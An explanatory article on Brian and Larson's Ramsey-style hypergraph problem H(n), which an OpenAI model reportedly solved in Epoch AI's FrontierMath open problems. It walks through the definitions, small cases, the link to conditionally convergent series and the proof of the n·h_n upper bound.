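# The Ramsey-style hypergraph problem solved by GPT-5.4 Pro: the question, the earlier bounds and the proof

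## What did the problem ask?

The Ramsey-style hypergraph problem is a question in combinatorics, the branch of mathematics that studies finite arrangements of objects. It asks how many elements a collection of overlapping sets can contain in total if, for any selection of those sets, at most n elements belong to exactly one selected set. Brian and Larson introduced the question in *Choosing between incompatible ideals* (2019), while working towards a result about infinite series, and wrote H(n) for the answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, later included it as *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved research problems that it uses to test language models.

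Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI language model, had solved the problem. The task was to improve an older lower bound on H(n) by a constant factor. The model did this and then proved that H(n) grows like n ln n, as Brian and Larson had conjectured.

### Hypergraphs, partitions and H(n)

A hypergraph consists of a set of vertices and a collection of subsets of that set, called edges. Edges can overlap and can contain any number of vertices, whereas every edge in an ordinary graph joins two. A vertex that lies in no edge is called isolated.

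One can picture the vertices as people and the edges as mailing lists. Someone chooses which lists to send a notice to, and wants as many people as possible to receive exactly one copy. People on none of the chosen lists, or on two or more, don't count.

A partition of size m is a set of m vertices together with a choice of edges such that each of the m vertices lies in exactly one chosen edge. The chosen edges may overlap at other vertices and may leave some of them uncovered, unlike a partition in the usual mathematical sense, which divides a whole set into non-overlapping pieces.

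For a given set P of edges, the largest partition consists of every vertex that lies in exactly one edge of P. The number of these vertices is the exactly-once count, u(P). A hypergraph therefore has no partition larger than n if and only if u(P) ≤ n for every set P of its edges. This restatement is the easiest form to work with, and GPT-5.4 Pro opened its answer with it in the transcript that Epoch AI published.

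H(n) is the largest number of vertices in a hypergraph that has no isolated vertices and satisfies u(P) ≤ n for every P. Without the condition on isolated vertices there would be no maximum, because one could add any number of vertices outside all the edges without changing any u(P).

### Two cases by hand

An example for n = 2 has three vertices a, b, c and the two edges {a,c} and {b,c}. Choosing either edge alone gives a count of 2, because its two vertices each lie in exactly one chosen edge. Choosing both edges also gives a count of 2, because a and b each lie in one chosen edge but c lies in two. No choice gives more than 2, so H(2) ≥ 3. The count stays at 2 because the edges share c. If the three vertices were instead in separate edges {a}, {b}, {c}, choosing all three edges would give a count of 3.

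Suppose a finite hypergraph has no isolated vertices and u(P) ≤ 2 for every P. If we remove edges one at a time for as long as every vertex still lies in some edge, each edge left at the end has at least one vertex that belongs to no other remaining edge. Choosing all the remaining edges therefore counts at least one vertex per edge, so there are at most two of them. Each has at most two vertices, because choosing an edge alone counts all its vertices. The remaining edges contain every vertex, so the hypergraph could have four vertices only if there were two such edges and they did not overlap, but choosing both would then give a count of 4. The hypergraph therefore has at most three vertices, and H(2) is exactly 3.

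A slightly larger example shows how vertices of different kinds work together. Epoch AI illustrates the definition with 8 vertices and 4 edges, which come originally from Brian and Larson's paper:

- A = {1, 3, 4, 5}
- B = {2, 3, 4, 5}
- C = {4, 5, 6, 7}
- D = {4, 5, 6, 8}

Vertices 1, 2, 7 and 8 each lie in one edge. Vertex 3 lies in A and B, vertex 6 in C and D, and vertices 4 and 5 in all four edges. The 15 ways to choose at least one edge fall into a few types.

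| Chosen edges | Number of such choices | Vertices in exactly one chosen edge | u(P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one edge | 4 | All its vertices | 4 |
| A and B, or C and D | 2 | 1, 2 or 7, 8 | 2 |
| One of A, B with one of C, D | 4 | For A and C: 1, 3, 6, 7 | 4 |
| Any three edges | 4 | For A, B and C: 1, 2, 6, 7 | 4 |
| All four edges | 1 | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 4 |

The count never passes 4, so H(4) ≥ 8. For example, the edges can be added in the order A, C, B, D. With A alone, the counted vertices are 1, 3, 4 and 5. Adding C removes 4 and 5 from the count, because they now lie in two chosen edges, and brings in 6 and 7. Adding B removes 3 and brings in 2, and adding D removes 6 and brings in 8, so the count stays at 4 throughout. A good hypergraph for this problem needs such losses for every order in which the edges are added, while having as many vertices as possible. Brian and Larson's upper bound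 rules out 9 vertices for n = 4, so H(4) = 8.

### Large hypergraphs must contain large partitions

Ramsey theory studies patterns that become unavoidable once a structure is large enough. In the standard example, any group of six people includes three who all know one another or three who are all strangers, while a group of five might include neither.

H(n) is a threshold of the same kind. Any hypergraph with no isolated vertices and more than H(n) vertices must contain a partition of size greater than n. Such a threshold exists only if hypergraphs with every count at most n cannot be arbitrarily large. The deletion argument used for n = 2 proves this for every n. It leaves at most n edges with at most n vertices each, so the hypergraph has at most n² vertices. Brian and Larson used this argument, with a short extra step for infinite hypergraphs, to prove that H(n) exists, and then proved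 a much sharper bound.

To prove a lower bound on H(n), one gives a witness, which is a large hypergraph that keeps every count at or below n. The three-vertex and eight-vertex examples are witnesses for H(2) ≥ 3 and H(4) ≥ 8. Checking a witness is routine for small n. By the deletion argument, a witness never needs more than n edges, so there are at most 2ⁿ sets of edges to check: 64 for n = 6, and about a million for n = 20. Brian and Larson give two 14-vertex witnesses for n = 6 and remark that a patient reader can check the 64 cases by hand.

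Finding a witness by computer search quickly becomes impractical as n grows. For n = 7 the answer, H(7) = 17, came from a computer search by Lauren Ostrea, an undergraduate, in 2022. According to Epoch AI's write-up of the problem, her program had to run overnight to rule out a hypergraph with 18 vertices. The write-up also includes an estimate for n = 15 and a target of 45 vertices. There are about 3.3 × 10¹⁶³ candidates even among hypergraphs with 15 edges of 14 or 15 vertices each, and a machine that tested 10¹⁸ of them per second would need on the order of 10¹³⁸ years. That figure counts the same hypergraph many times under different numberings of its vertices, but 45 vertices have only about 10⁵⁶ numberings, so removing the repeats would still leave far too many candidates to test. Finding a large witness therefore requires a principle for building one.

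The question was suitable for testing AI because an answer is easier to check than to find. Every problem in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems has a verifier, a purpose-built computer program that can check a proposed answer even though nobody knew one beforehand. But at n = 100 there can be 2¹⁰⁰ choices of edges, about 10³⁰, which is too many for any computer to try one by one. A claim about every n also covers infinitely many hypergraphs, so somebody has to prove from the construction itself that the counts stay low.

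### The task for AI systems

Epoch AI's prompt starts from a lower bound in Brian and Larson's paper, H(n) ≥ k_n, where the sequence k_n is defined recursively.

The numbers k_n start with k_1 = 1. For larger n, k_n = a + k_a + k_b, where a is n/2 rounded down and b is n/2 rounded up.

This gives k_2 = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and k_4 = 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, the sizes of the two witnesses above.

The task was to show that H(n) ≥ c·k_n for some constant c greater than 1. The improvement could fail for small n, but it had to hold by n = 15, where k_15 = 43. A solution therefore needed a hypergraph with at least 44 vertices for n = 15, where the known upper bound was 49. The prompt gave no value for c, so any proportional gain would have been enough, however small. A fixed gain of, say, five vertices would not have qualified, because k_n grows without limit and the ratio of the new bound to k_n would approach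 1.

An answer had to be a Python function that takes n and returns the edges of a witness as a line of text, with the vertices numbered from 1. The function had to finish within ten minutes on an ordinary laptop for every n up to 100. This program was meant to demonstrate the bound, and the prompt did not mention a written proof.

An archived copy of Epoch AI's page shows that the problem earlier came in three versions. The "full problem" was the general task. The warm-up was to construct a single hypergraph with at least 64 vertices, at most 20 edges and no partition larger than 20, which mathematicians already knew how to do. The "single challenge" raised 64 to 66, which meant proving that H(20) ≥ 66. (By the deletion argument, the limit of 20 edges does not make the task harder.) According to the original write-up, 66 was a compromise, because a lower target might have been too easy and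 a higher one might have been impossible. The upper bound for n = 20 was 71.

A solution to the full problem might not solve the single challenge. Since k_20 = 60, a constant c barely above 1 requires only 61 vertices at n = 20, while the single challenge requires 66. Conversely, one hypergraph with 66 vertices would solve the single challenge without giving a rule for building a witness for every n.

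### How mathematicians describe the growth of H(n)

Brian and Larson's conjecture requires much more than the full problem did, and stating it takes some notation. The natural logarithm, ln n, is the power to which one must raise e, about 2.718, to get n. The base-2 logarithm, log₂ n, is the power to which one must raise 2 to get n, which is roughly the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1. For every n, log₂ n is about 1.443 times ln n.

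The harmonic number h_t is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/t. It grows slowly and stays close to ln t + 0.577. For t = 100, the sum is about 5.187 and the approximation gives 5.182. Brian and Larson's upper bound on H(n) is n times h_n. For n = 4, this is 4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), or about 8.33, so 9 vertices are impossible.

An error term written O(n) is at most some fixed multiple of n once n is large. A term written o(n log n) is one whose ratio to n log n tends to 0 as n grows. The base of the logarithm does not affect this, because changing it only multiplies log n by a constant.

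Brian and Larson conjectured that H(n) = n ln n + o(n log n), meaning that the ratio of H(n) to n ln n tends to 1. Their lower bound k_n is about half of n log₂ n, or roughly 0.72 n ln n. Improving k_n by any constant factor above 1, even 1.001, would have met the constant-factor requirement for large n. If the conjecture is true, the ratio of H(n) to k_n tends to 2 ln 2, about 1.386, so H(n) is eventually nearly 39 percent larger than k_n.

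Even a full proof of the conjecture would give little information about any particular n, because the smaller terms shrink so slowly relative to the largest. The upper bound is about n ln n + 0.577n, and at n = 100 the second term is still about an eighth of the first.

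## Why did mathematicians want to know H(n)?

H(n) came out of a question about infinite series. Some series converge only because their positive and negative terms cancel, and keeping only some of the terms can make the sum grow without limit. Brian and Larson wanted to know how many such series can be made to do this by keeping the same positions in each, and an upper bound on H(n) gives a guarantee about that number. According to Epoch AI's write-up, this connection is the main reason mathematicians are interested in the sequence. Brian estimated on Epoch AI's problem page that about ten mathematicians knew the problem well and that five to ten had seriously tried to solve it.

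### Sending a series to infinity

An infinite series converges if its running totals approach a finite number. It converges conditionally if it converges but its running totals would grow without limit if every minus sign became a plus. The standard example is 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ..., which converges to ln 2, about 0.693, although 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... has no finite sum. In every conditionally convergent series, the positive terms alone add up to +∞ and the negative terms alone to −∞.

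Let A be a set of positions (indices) in the series. A sends the series to infinity if the running total of the terms at those positions, added in order, tends to +∞ or to −∞. A total that swings up and down forever without tending to either doesn't count. In the example, the odd positions send the series to +∞ and the even positions send it to −∞.

A single series is easy to send to infinity, because A can be the set of positions of its positive terms. With several series, the same A has to work for all of them, and a position with a positive term in one series may have a negative term in another. A is allowed to send some of the series to +∞ and others to −∞.

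The question comes from set theory. In *The subseries number*, Brendle, Brian and Hamkins (2018) asked how many index sets are needed for every conditionally convergent series to diverge on at least one of them. They proved that the number is uncountable, so no list numbered 1, 2, 3, ... contains enough sets, even if the list is infinite. Later, in *Subseries Numbers for Convergent Subseries*, van der Vlugt (2025) studied a version in which the chosen part of the series has to converge.

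One can also exchange the roles of sets and series and ask for the smallest number of series such that no single index set A sends all of them to infinity. The answer turned out to be four, although Brian had expected this number to be uncountable too. There was some reason to expect that, because a single reordering of the terms, with none left out, can send every series in an infinite list to +∞ or −∞.

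### Three series, but not four

Brian (2018), in *Three conditionally convergent series*, proved that for any three conditionally convergent series, some A sends all three to infinity. (The published version added "but not four" to the title.) The proof for two series is short. The positions fall into four classes by the signs of the two terms, and either one class or the union of two works as A.

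The same method can fail for three series. Brian's example is:

- X: 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + ...
- Y: 1 + 0 − 1/3 + 0 + 1/5 + 0 − ...
- Z: 0 + 1/2 + 0 − 1/4 + 0 + 1/6 + ...

Here the signs sort the positions by their remainder after division by 4. Each class has the following effect on the three series.

| Positions | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 9, ... | +∞ | +∞ | 0 |
| 3, 7, 11, ... | +∞ | −∞ | 0 |
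| 2, 6, 10, ... | −∞ | 0 | +∞ |
| 4, 8, 12, ... | −∞ | 0 | −∞ |

Y goes to infinity only if the positive terms of X in A, which are at odd positions, add up to +∞. Z goes to infinity only if the negative terms of X in A, which are at even positions, add up to −∞. None of the 15 ways to combine whole classes sends all three series to infinity. For example, the classes 1, 5, 9, ... and 2, 6, 10, ... together send Y and Z to +∞, but X becomes 1 − 1/2 + 1/5 − 1/6 + ..., which converges.

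Taking only half of the second class solves the problem. Let A consist of 1, 5, 9, 13, ... and 2, 10, 18, 26, .... Y and Z still go to +∞. Up to position N, the positive terms of X in A add up to about (1/4) ln N and the negative terms to about half that in absolute value, so X also goes to +∞. Brian's proof for three arbitrary series creates imbalances of this kind, where the positive and negative terms both have infinite totals but one total grows faster.

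Fedor Nazarov found four series for which no such imbalance helps and posted them in 2017 on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians. He divided the positions into consecutive blocks of even length, and the terms within each block follow a simple pattern. Block m has length b_m, which is far greater than the total length of all earlier blocks.

| Block | Series 1 | Series 2 | Series 3 | Series 4 |
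|---|---|---|---|---|
| m odd | 1/m, −1/m, ... | 1/m, −1/m, ... | 1/b_m, −1/b_m, ... | 0, 0, ... |
| m even | 1/m, −1/m, ... | −1/m, 1/m, ... | 0, 0, ... | 1/b_m, −1/b_m, ... |

Suppose that A makes series 3 and 4 diverge to +∞. Then in infinitely many odd-numbered blocks, A must contain over b_m/m² more odd positions than even ones. Otherwise each block would eventually contribute at most 1/m² to series 3, and the sum of 1/m² is finite.

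In series 1 and 2, each position in this excess contributes 1/m instead of 1/b_m, so the excess adds more than b_m/m³. If the blocks grow fast enough, this amount is larger than the combined contribution of all earlier blocks, so the running totals of series 1 and 2 are both positive at the end of infinitely many odd-numbered blocks.

The same argument for series 4 gives infinitely many even-numbered blocks after which series 1 is positive and series 2 is negative. Series 2 therefore changes sign infinitely often, so it goes to neither +∞ nor −∞. The same happens to series 2 if series 3 and 4 both go to −∞, and to series 1 if they go to opposite infinities. So no A makes all four series each go to +∞ or −∞.

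### How many series guarantee n?

Any three of Nazarov's series can go to infinity together, so one can ask how many series are needed to guarantee that n of them can. Brian and Larson defined ß(n) as the smallest k such that, for any k conditionally convergent series, some A sends at least n of them to infinity. Brian's theorem gives ß(3) = 3, and Nazarov's example gives ß(4) ≥ 5.

Brian and Larson used H(n) to prove that ß(n) exists for every n. This was not obvious, because there might have been arbitrarily large collections from which no A could send, say, ten series to infinity.

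They also extended Nazarov's construction to get a lower bound. Their example has n main series and n control series, in pairs. If A sends a control series to infinity, its main partner cannot go to the same infinity as any other main series. At most two main series can be the only one at their infinity, one at +∞ and one at −∞, so A sends both members of a pair to infinity in at most two pairs. It therefore sends at most n + 2 of the 2n series to infinity. Hence ß(n + 3) > 2n, or equivalently ß(n) ≥ 2n − 5. At n = 4 this gives only 3, which is weaker than Nazarov's bound, but it shows that for large n one needs at least nearly twice as many series as one wants to send to infinity.

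### From series to ideals

To find an upper bound on ß(n), Brian and Larson first replaced each series with a pair of ideals. An ideal on a set is a collection of subsets regarded as small. It contains every finite subset, every subset of any member, and the union of any two members.

A conditionally convergent series gives two ideals on the set of positions:

- The positive ideal contains every set of positions on which the positive terms have a finite sum.
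- The negative ideal contains every set of positions on which the negative terms have a finite sum.

If A belongs only to the negative ideal, it sends the series to +∞, because the positive terms in A have an infinite total and the negative terms can't cancel it. If A belongs only to the positive ideal, it sends the series to −∞. Brian and Larson say that A chooses between two ideals if it belongs to exactly one of them.

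The two ideals of a series are also incompatible, meaning that the whole set can be split into two parts, one from each ideal, although neither ideal contains the whole set. The set of positions of the positive terms is in the negative ideal, and the set of remaining positions is in the positive ideal.

I(n) is the smallest k such that, for any k pairs of incompatible ideals on any set, some subset chooses between at least n of the pairs. Any I(n) conditionally convergent series give I(n) such pairs, and a set that chooses between n of the pairs sends the n corresponding series to infinity, so ß(n) ≤ I(n).

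The two numbers can differ, because a set can send a series to infinity without choosing between its ideals. The set made up of 1, 5, 9, ... and 2, 10, 18, ... sends X to +∞, but the positive and negative terms of X both have infinite totals on it, so it is in neither ideal. No set chooses between the ideals for X, Y and Z together, because any set that chooses for Y and Z makes both totals for X infinite. So I(3) ≥ 4, although ß(3) = 3. Ideals record whether a total is finite, but not which of two infinite totals grows faster.

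The difference is greater for infinite collections. Brian and Larson proved that for any infinite collection of conditionally convergent series, a single set sends infinitely many of them to +∞. But they also constructed an infinite sequence of pairs of incompatible ideals for which no set chooses between infinitely many of the pairs.

### From ideals to a table of signs

The definition of I(n) still involves infinite sets, but the problem turns out to be finite. Given k pairs of ideals, each set that belongs to at least one ideal of every pair gives a row with k entries. The entry for a pair is + or − depending on which of its ideals contains the set, or blank if both do. The table for X, Y and Z above has four such rows, if one reads +∞ as +, −∞ as − and 0 as a blank. Mathematicians call such a row a partial function with two values, because it assigns one of two values to some columns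 and leaves the rest undefined.

For any k pairs of incompatible ideals, the table of all such rows is full, meaning every column contains at least one + and at least one −. To find a + in a given column, we start with the part of the set that belongs to the + ideal in the incompatible split for that pair. The splits for the other k − 1 pairs cut this part into 2^(k−1) pieces. Each piece lies on one side of every split, so it gives a valid row. If every piece also belonged to the − ideal of the original pair, so would their union, and then the − ideal would contain the whole set, which is impossible. So at least one piece has a + in the column. The same argument with the other part gives a −.

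We can take the union of the sets corresponding to any chosen rows. If a column has a + in at least one of these rows and a − in none, all the chosen sets belong to the + ideal of that column's pair, and so does their union. The set with the + isn't in the − ideal, so the union, which contains it, isn't either. The union therefore belongs to exactly one of the two ideals. This isn't guaranteed if the column has both signs among the chosen rows.

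The finite problem is to choose rows so that as many columns as possible contain exactly one of the two signs in those rows. Brian and Larson proved that I(n) is the smallest k for which every full table with k columns allows n such columns. Their proof also converts any full table back into pairs of incompatible ideals, so the tables give the exact value of I(n) rather than only a bound.

In the table for X, Y and Z, no choice of rows gives more than two such columns. For example, the first and third rows give Y and Z but have opposite signs for X. Brian and Larson illustrate I(3) > 3 with a smaller table of three rows, in which each row fills two columns and any two rows differ in the column they share.

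### From signs to hypergraphs

The last step is to erase the signs and record only which columns each row fills. The columns become the vertices of a hypergraph, and the filled columns of each row form an edge. Every column of a full table contains a sign, so the hypergraph has no isolated vertices. The table for X, Y and Z gives the edges {X,Y} and {X,Z}, which form the three-vertex hypergraph that proves H(2) ≥ 3.

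If the table has more than H(n) columns, the hypergraph must contain a partition of size at least n + 1. There are then some edges for which at least n + 1 vertices lie in exactly one of them. Choose one row of the table for each of these edges. Each of the n + 1 columns has a sign in only one chosen row, so it cannot contain both signs. A table with H(n) + 1 columns is therefore always large enough, and

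I(n + 1) ≤ H(n) + 1.

Since I(n + 1) ≤ H(n) + 1 and H(2) = 3, I(3) is at most 4, and the example of X, Y and Z shows that it is exactly 4. Combined with the inequality for series, this bound gives ß(n + 1) ≤ I(n + 1) ≤ H(n) + 1. The existence of H(n) therefore proves that ß(n) exists, and Brian and Larson's upper bound of about n ln n applies to all three quantities. Since H(3) = 5, ß(4) is at most 6, and Nazarov's example shows that it is at least 5.

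### Lower bounds do not carry over

An upper bound on H(n) gives an upper bound on I(n + 1), but lower bounds don't carry over in the same way, because H(n) ignores the signs. A vertex that lies in two chosen edges doesn't count towards a partition, whereas the corresponding column still counts for I if the two rows have the same sign there. The sign problem can therefore have better solutions than those the hypergraph gives, so I(n + 1) might be smaller than H(n) + 1.

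To get a lower bound on I from a witness for H(n), one must assign signs to its edges without making any of these extra solutions too good. There are only two signs, so among any three edges that share a vertex, at least two have the same sign at that vertex.

For example, in the eight-vertex witness for n = 4, vertices 4 and 5 lie in all four edges, A, B, C and D. Suppose they have a + in A and B and a − in C and D, while A and B disagree at 3 and C and D disagree at 6. Each edge needs two rows to give vertices 1, 2, 7 and 8 both signs. Choosing A and B then gives four good columns, 1, 2, 4 and 5, whereas the hypergraph count was 2. No choice gives more than four, so this witness still proves I(5) ≥ 9. In a different witness, the agreements might raise the count above n whatever the signs.

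Brian and Larson's lower bound k_n comes from hypergraphs with suitable signs, so it also gives I(n + 1) ≥ k_n + 1. This and their upper bounds determine the first six values of I(n), which are 1, 2, 4, 6, 9 and 11. The next value, I(7), is either 14 or 15, because k_6 = 13 gives I(7) ≥ 14 and H(6) = 14 gives I(7) ≤ 15. The 14-vertex witnesses for n = 6 don't show which is correct, and Brian and Larson left the question open. For the same reason, GPT-5.4 Pro's lower bound on H(n) does not by itself improve the lower bounds on I(n) or ß(n).

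## Why can H(n) not exceed about n ln n?

A single hypergraph can prove a lower bound on H(n), but proving an upper bound means ruling out every hypergraph with too many vertices, which Brian and Larson did by averaging. They grouped the possible choices of edges by size and averaged the number of vertices covered exactly once within each group. If none of these averages exceeds n, the hypergraph has at most n(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n) vertices, which is n·h_n. The proof uses only counting arguments and starts from a much weaker bound.

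### The easy bound of n²

For finite hypergraphs, the deletion argument used for n = 2 leaves at most n edges with at most n vertices each, so H(n) ≤ n².

Brian and Larson call a hypergraph economical if it has no isolated vertices and deleting any edge would isolate at least one. For example, the triangle with edges {a,b}, {b,c} and {a,c} is not economical, but deleting any one edge makes it so. Deleting edges cannot create a larger partition, because any choice of the remaining edges was already possible. So to bound H(n), we only need to consider economical hypergraphs.

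An infinite hypergraph also contains large partitions. If we choose any n² + 1 of its vertices and restrict every edge to them, we get a finite hypergraph with no isolated vertices, so it contains a partition of size greater than n. Each restricted edge in that partition comes from at least one original edge, and choosing one original for each gives a partition of the same size in the infinite hypergraph.

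Brian and Larson note that either the sunflower lemma or the Sauer–Shelah lemma, two well-known theorems about large families of sets, also gives a one- or two-paragraph proof that H(n) exists. They preferred the deletion argument because it is elementary and self-contained.

The bound n² is far too high. A hypergraph could reach it only with n edges of n vertices each and no overlaps. Choosing all of those edges would then give n² vertices in exactly one chosen edge, when at most n are allowed. In any valid hypergraph, choosing all the edges shows that at most n vertices have degree 1, meaning that they lie in only one edge. The other vertices lie in at least two edges each. Since the edges have at most n² places for vertices in total, there are at most (n² + n)/2 vertices. For n = 3, this lowers the bound from 9 to 6.

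That improvement uses only single edges and the set of all edges. Brian and Larson's full proof also uses edge sets of every size in between.

### Counting the vertices by degree

From here on, the hypergraph is economical, so it has at most n edges. If it has fewer, we add empty edges until it has n. These contain no vertices, so they do not affect any count.

Let d_k be the number of vertices of degree k. The hypergraph has no isolated vertices and only n edges, so every degree is between 1 and n, and the number of vertices is d_1 + d_2 + ... + d_n. The eight-vertex witness for n = 4 has d_1 = 4, d_2 = 2, d_3 = 0 and d_4 = 2.

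Now suppose we delete j of the n edges and choose all the rest. There are C(n, j) ways to do this, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j things out of n. It is also the entry in position j of row n of Pascal's triangle, counting rows and positions from 0.

A vertex of degree k counts towards u(P) if the deletion removes all but one of its k edges. There are k possibilities for the edge that stays. The deletion has then used up k − 1 of its j edges, and the other j − k + 1 must come from the n − k edges that do not contain the vertex. The vertex therefore counts in

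k × C(n − k, j − k + 1)

of the choices. If k is greater than j + 1, it counts in none of them, because j deletions are too few to leave only one of its edges.

We can check this against the eight-vertex witness with j = 2, where the choices are the six pairs of edges. A vertex of degree 1 counts in 1 × C(3, 1) = 3 pairs, a vertex of degree 2 counts in 2 × C(2, 1) = 4 pairs, and a vertex of degree 4 counts in none. There are four vertices of degree 1 and two of degree 2, so the total is 4 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 20. Adding the counts pair by pair also gives 20, since A with B and C with D give 2 each and the other four pairs give 4 each.

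For any hypergraph with all counts at most n, the total over the C(n, j) choices is at most n × C(n, j). Each j from 0 to n − 1 therefore gives an inequality:

d_1·C(n−1, j) + 2·d_2·C(n−2, j−1) + ... + (j+1)·d_(j+1)·C(n−j−1, 0) ≤ n·C(n, j).

(Brian and Larson write m_k for k·d_k. Their displayed version has a misprint, m_j where the argument requires m_k.)

With j = 0, the inequality is d_1 ≤ n. With j = n − 1, it is d_1 + 2d_2 + ... + n·d_n ≤ n², which limits the total size of the edges. These two conditions give the bound (n² + n)/2, and the other n − 2 inequalities are new.

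### The case n = 3

For n = 3 there are three inequalities. The method is to multiply each by a suitable weight and add them up.

| Edges deleted | Inequality | Weight | Weighted inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | d_1 ≤ 3 | 1 | d_1 ≤ 3 |
| 1 | 2d_1 + 2d_2 ≤ 9 | 1/2 | d_1 + d_2 ≤ 4.5 |
| 2 | d_1 + 2d_2 + 3d_3 ≤ 9 | 1 | d_1 + 2d_2 + 3d_3 ≤ 9 |

The last column adds up to 3d_1 + 3d_2 + 3d_3 ≤ 16.5. The left side is three times the number of vertices, so there are at most 5.5 vertices. Since the number of vertices must be an integer, H(3) ≤ 5.

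The edges {1,2}, {1,3,4} and {1,3,5} form a witness with five vertices, so H(3) = 5. It has d_1 = 3, d_2 = 1 and d_3 = 1. The left sides of the three original inequalities are 3, 8 and 8, and their limits are 3, 9 and 9. The weighted sum of the left sides is 3 + 4 + 8 = 15, which is three times five.

### Combining the inequalities for every n

The weights 1, 1/2, 1 are the reciprocals of 1, 2, 1, which is row 2 of Pascal's triangle. For general n, Brian and Larson use the reciprocals of row n − 1, so they multiply the inequality for j deletions by 1/C(n−1, j). They chose these weights so that every d_k has the same coefficient in the combined inequality, like the 3 above. The left side is then a multiple of the number of vertices, whatever their degrees.

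To check that this works, fix a degree k. In the combined inequality, the coefficient of d_k is k times the sum of the fractions

C(n−k, j−k+1) / C(n−1, j)

for j from k − 1 to n − 1. We need this sum to be n/k, so that the coefficient is n.

The first step is to rewrite the fraction so that j appears only in the numerator. Suppose that a club of n − 1 people elects a committee of j members, and k − 1 of the committee members become officers. If the club picks the committee first and then the officers, there are C(n−1, j) × C(j, k−1) outcomes. If it picks the officers first and then fills the other j − k + 1 places from the remaining n − k people, there are C(n−1, k−1) × C(n−k, j−k+1) outcomes. Both products count the same thing, so they are equal, and rearranging gives

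C(n−k, j−k+1) / C(n−1, j) = C(j, k−1) / C(n−1, k−1).

The denominator on the right is the same for every j, so it remains only to add up the numerators C(j, k−1). The hockey-stick identity gives their sum:

C(k−1, k−1) + C(k, k−1) + ... + C(n−1, k−1) = C(n, k).

The name comes from the shape these entries make in Pascal's triangle. The identity holds because both sides count the ways to pick k numbers from 1 to n, with the sum grouping them by the largest number picked. If the largest is j + 1, the other k − 1 numbers come from 1 to j, which gives C(j, k−1) possibilities. For k = 2 and n = 4, the identity is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

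The fractions therefore sum to C(n, k)/C(n−1, k−1) = n/k. Multiplying by k gives every d_k a coefficient of n, so the left side of the combined inequality is n times the number of vertices.

On the right side, the term for j deletions is n·C(n, j)/C(n−1, j). The ratio of the two binomial coefficients is n/(n − j), so the term equals n²/(n − j). As j runs from 0 to n − 1, the denominator takes every value from n down to 1, and the terms add up to n²·h_n. Dividing both sides by n gives Brian and Larson's theorem:

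H(n) ≤ n(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n).

### The same bound from a random order

The weights are easier to understand if we choose the edges one at a time in a random order. Each vertex is new at exactly one step, when we choose the first edge that contains it. The number of vertices is therefore the sum, over all the steps, of the average number of new vertices.

A vertex is new at step s if the edge at that step is the first to contain it. Every new vertex therefore lies in exactly one of the first s edges, and at most n vertices do. For each of these n or fewer vertices, the one edge among the first s that contains it is equally likely to be at any of the s positions, so it is last with probability 1/s. On average, at most n/s vertices are new at step s. Summing n/s from s = 1 to n gives n·h_n again.

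If a_s is the average exactly-once count over all choices of s edges, this argument gives an exact formula for the number of vertices:

a_1 + a_2/2 + a_3/3 + ... + a_n/n.

For the eight-vertex witness, the averages are 4, 10/3, 4 and 4, and the formula gives 4 + 5/3 + 4/3 + 1 = 8. If every average were 4, the total would be 8⅓. The whole difference of ⅓ comes from two pairs of edges, A with B and C with D, whose counts are only 2.

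The limit also depends on the number of edges. A hypergraph with m edges and all counts at most n has at most n·h_m vertices, because there are only m steps. With fewer than n edges, the limit is therefore at least one vertex below n·h_n.

### How good is the bound?

Brian and Larson turn the sum into a formula with a standard estimate, h_n < ln n + γ + 1/(2n). Here γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.5772. Multiplying by n gives

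H(n) < n ln n + γn + 1/2.

For n = 100, the sum is about 518.7, so H(100) is at most 518, whereas the easy bound is 10,000. For small n, the sum is very close to the true value.

| n | n² | n·h_n | Rounded down | H(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 8.33 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 25 | 11.42 | 11 | 10 |
| 6 | 36 | 14.7 | 14 | 14 |
| 7 | 49 | 18.15 | 18 | 17 |

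Ostrea's computer search ruled out 18 vertices for n = 7. For n = 5, Brian and Larson ruled out 11 vertices by hand, with separate cases for different edge sizes. In the simplest case, every edge has at most three vertices. Five such edges contain at most 15 vertices, counting repeats, so at most four of the 11 vertices can lie in more than one edge. At least seven therefore lie in exactly one edge, so choosing all the edges gives a count of at least 7.

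Nobody has found a better general upper bound. According to Epoch AI's write-up, Jacob Page, a master's student at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, tried to find one in his 2021 thesis but failed. Mathematicians who knew the problem suspected that the lower bound would be easier to improve, partly because the upper bound was much harder to prove, while the proof of the lower bound felt "somewhat coarse and inefficient".

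### What would a hypergraph need to reach the bound?

The combined inequality is an equality only if all n of the separate inequalities are, since every weight is positive. This determines the degrees one by one. With j = 0, equality means that d_1 = n. With j = 1, it means that n(n − 1) + 2d_2 = n², so d_2 = n/2. Continuing in the same way gives

d_k = n/k for every k from 1 to n.

So the ideal hypergraph has n vertices of degree 1, n/2 of degree 2, n/3 of degree 3, and so on down to a single vertex that lies in all n edges. High degrees matter as much as low ones. For n = 1,000, this profile has about 2,929 vertices with degrees from 1 to 10, about 2,258 from 11 to 100, and about 2,298 from 101 to 1,000, so a hypergraph with only degrees up to 10 would miss most of the total.

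These values of d_k satisfy all n inequalities exactly, so no other choice of weights could give a smaller bound than n·h_n. Improving the upper bound would require information that is lost in averaging, such as the fact that vertex counts are whole numbers or that individual counts can differ from the average.

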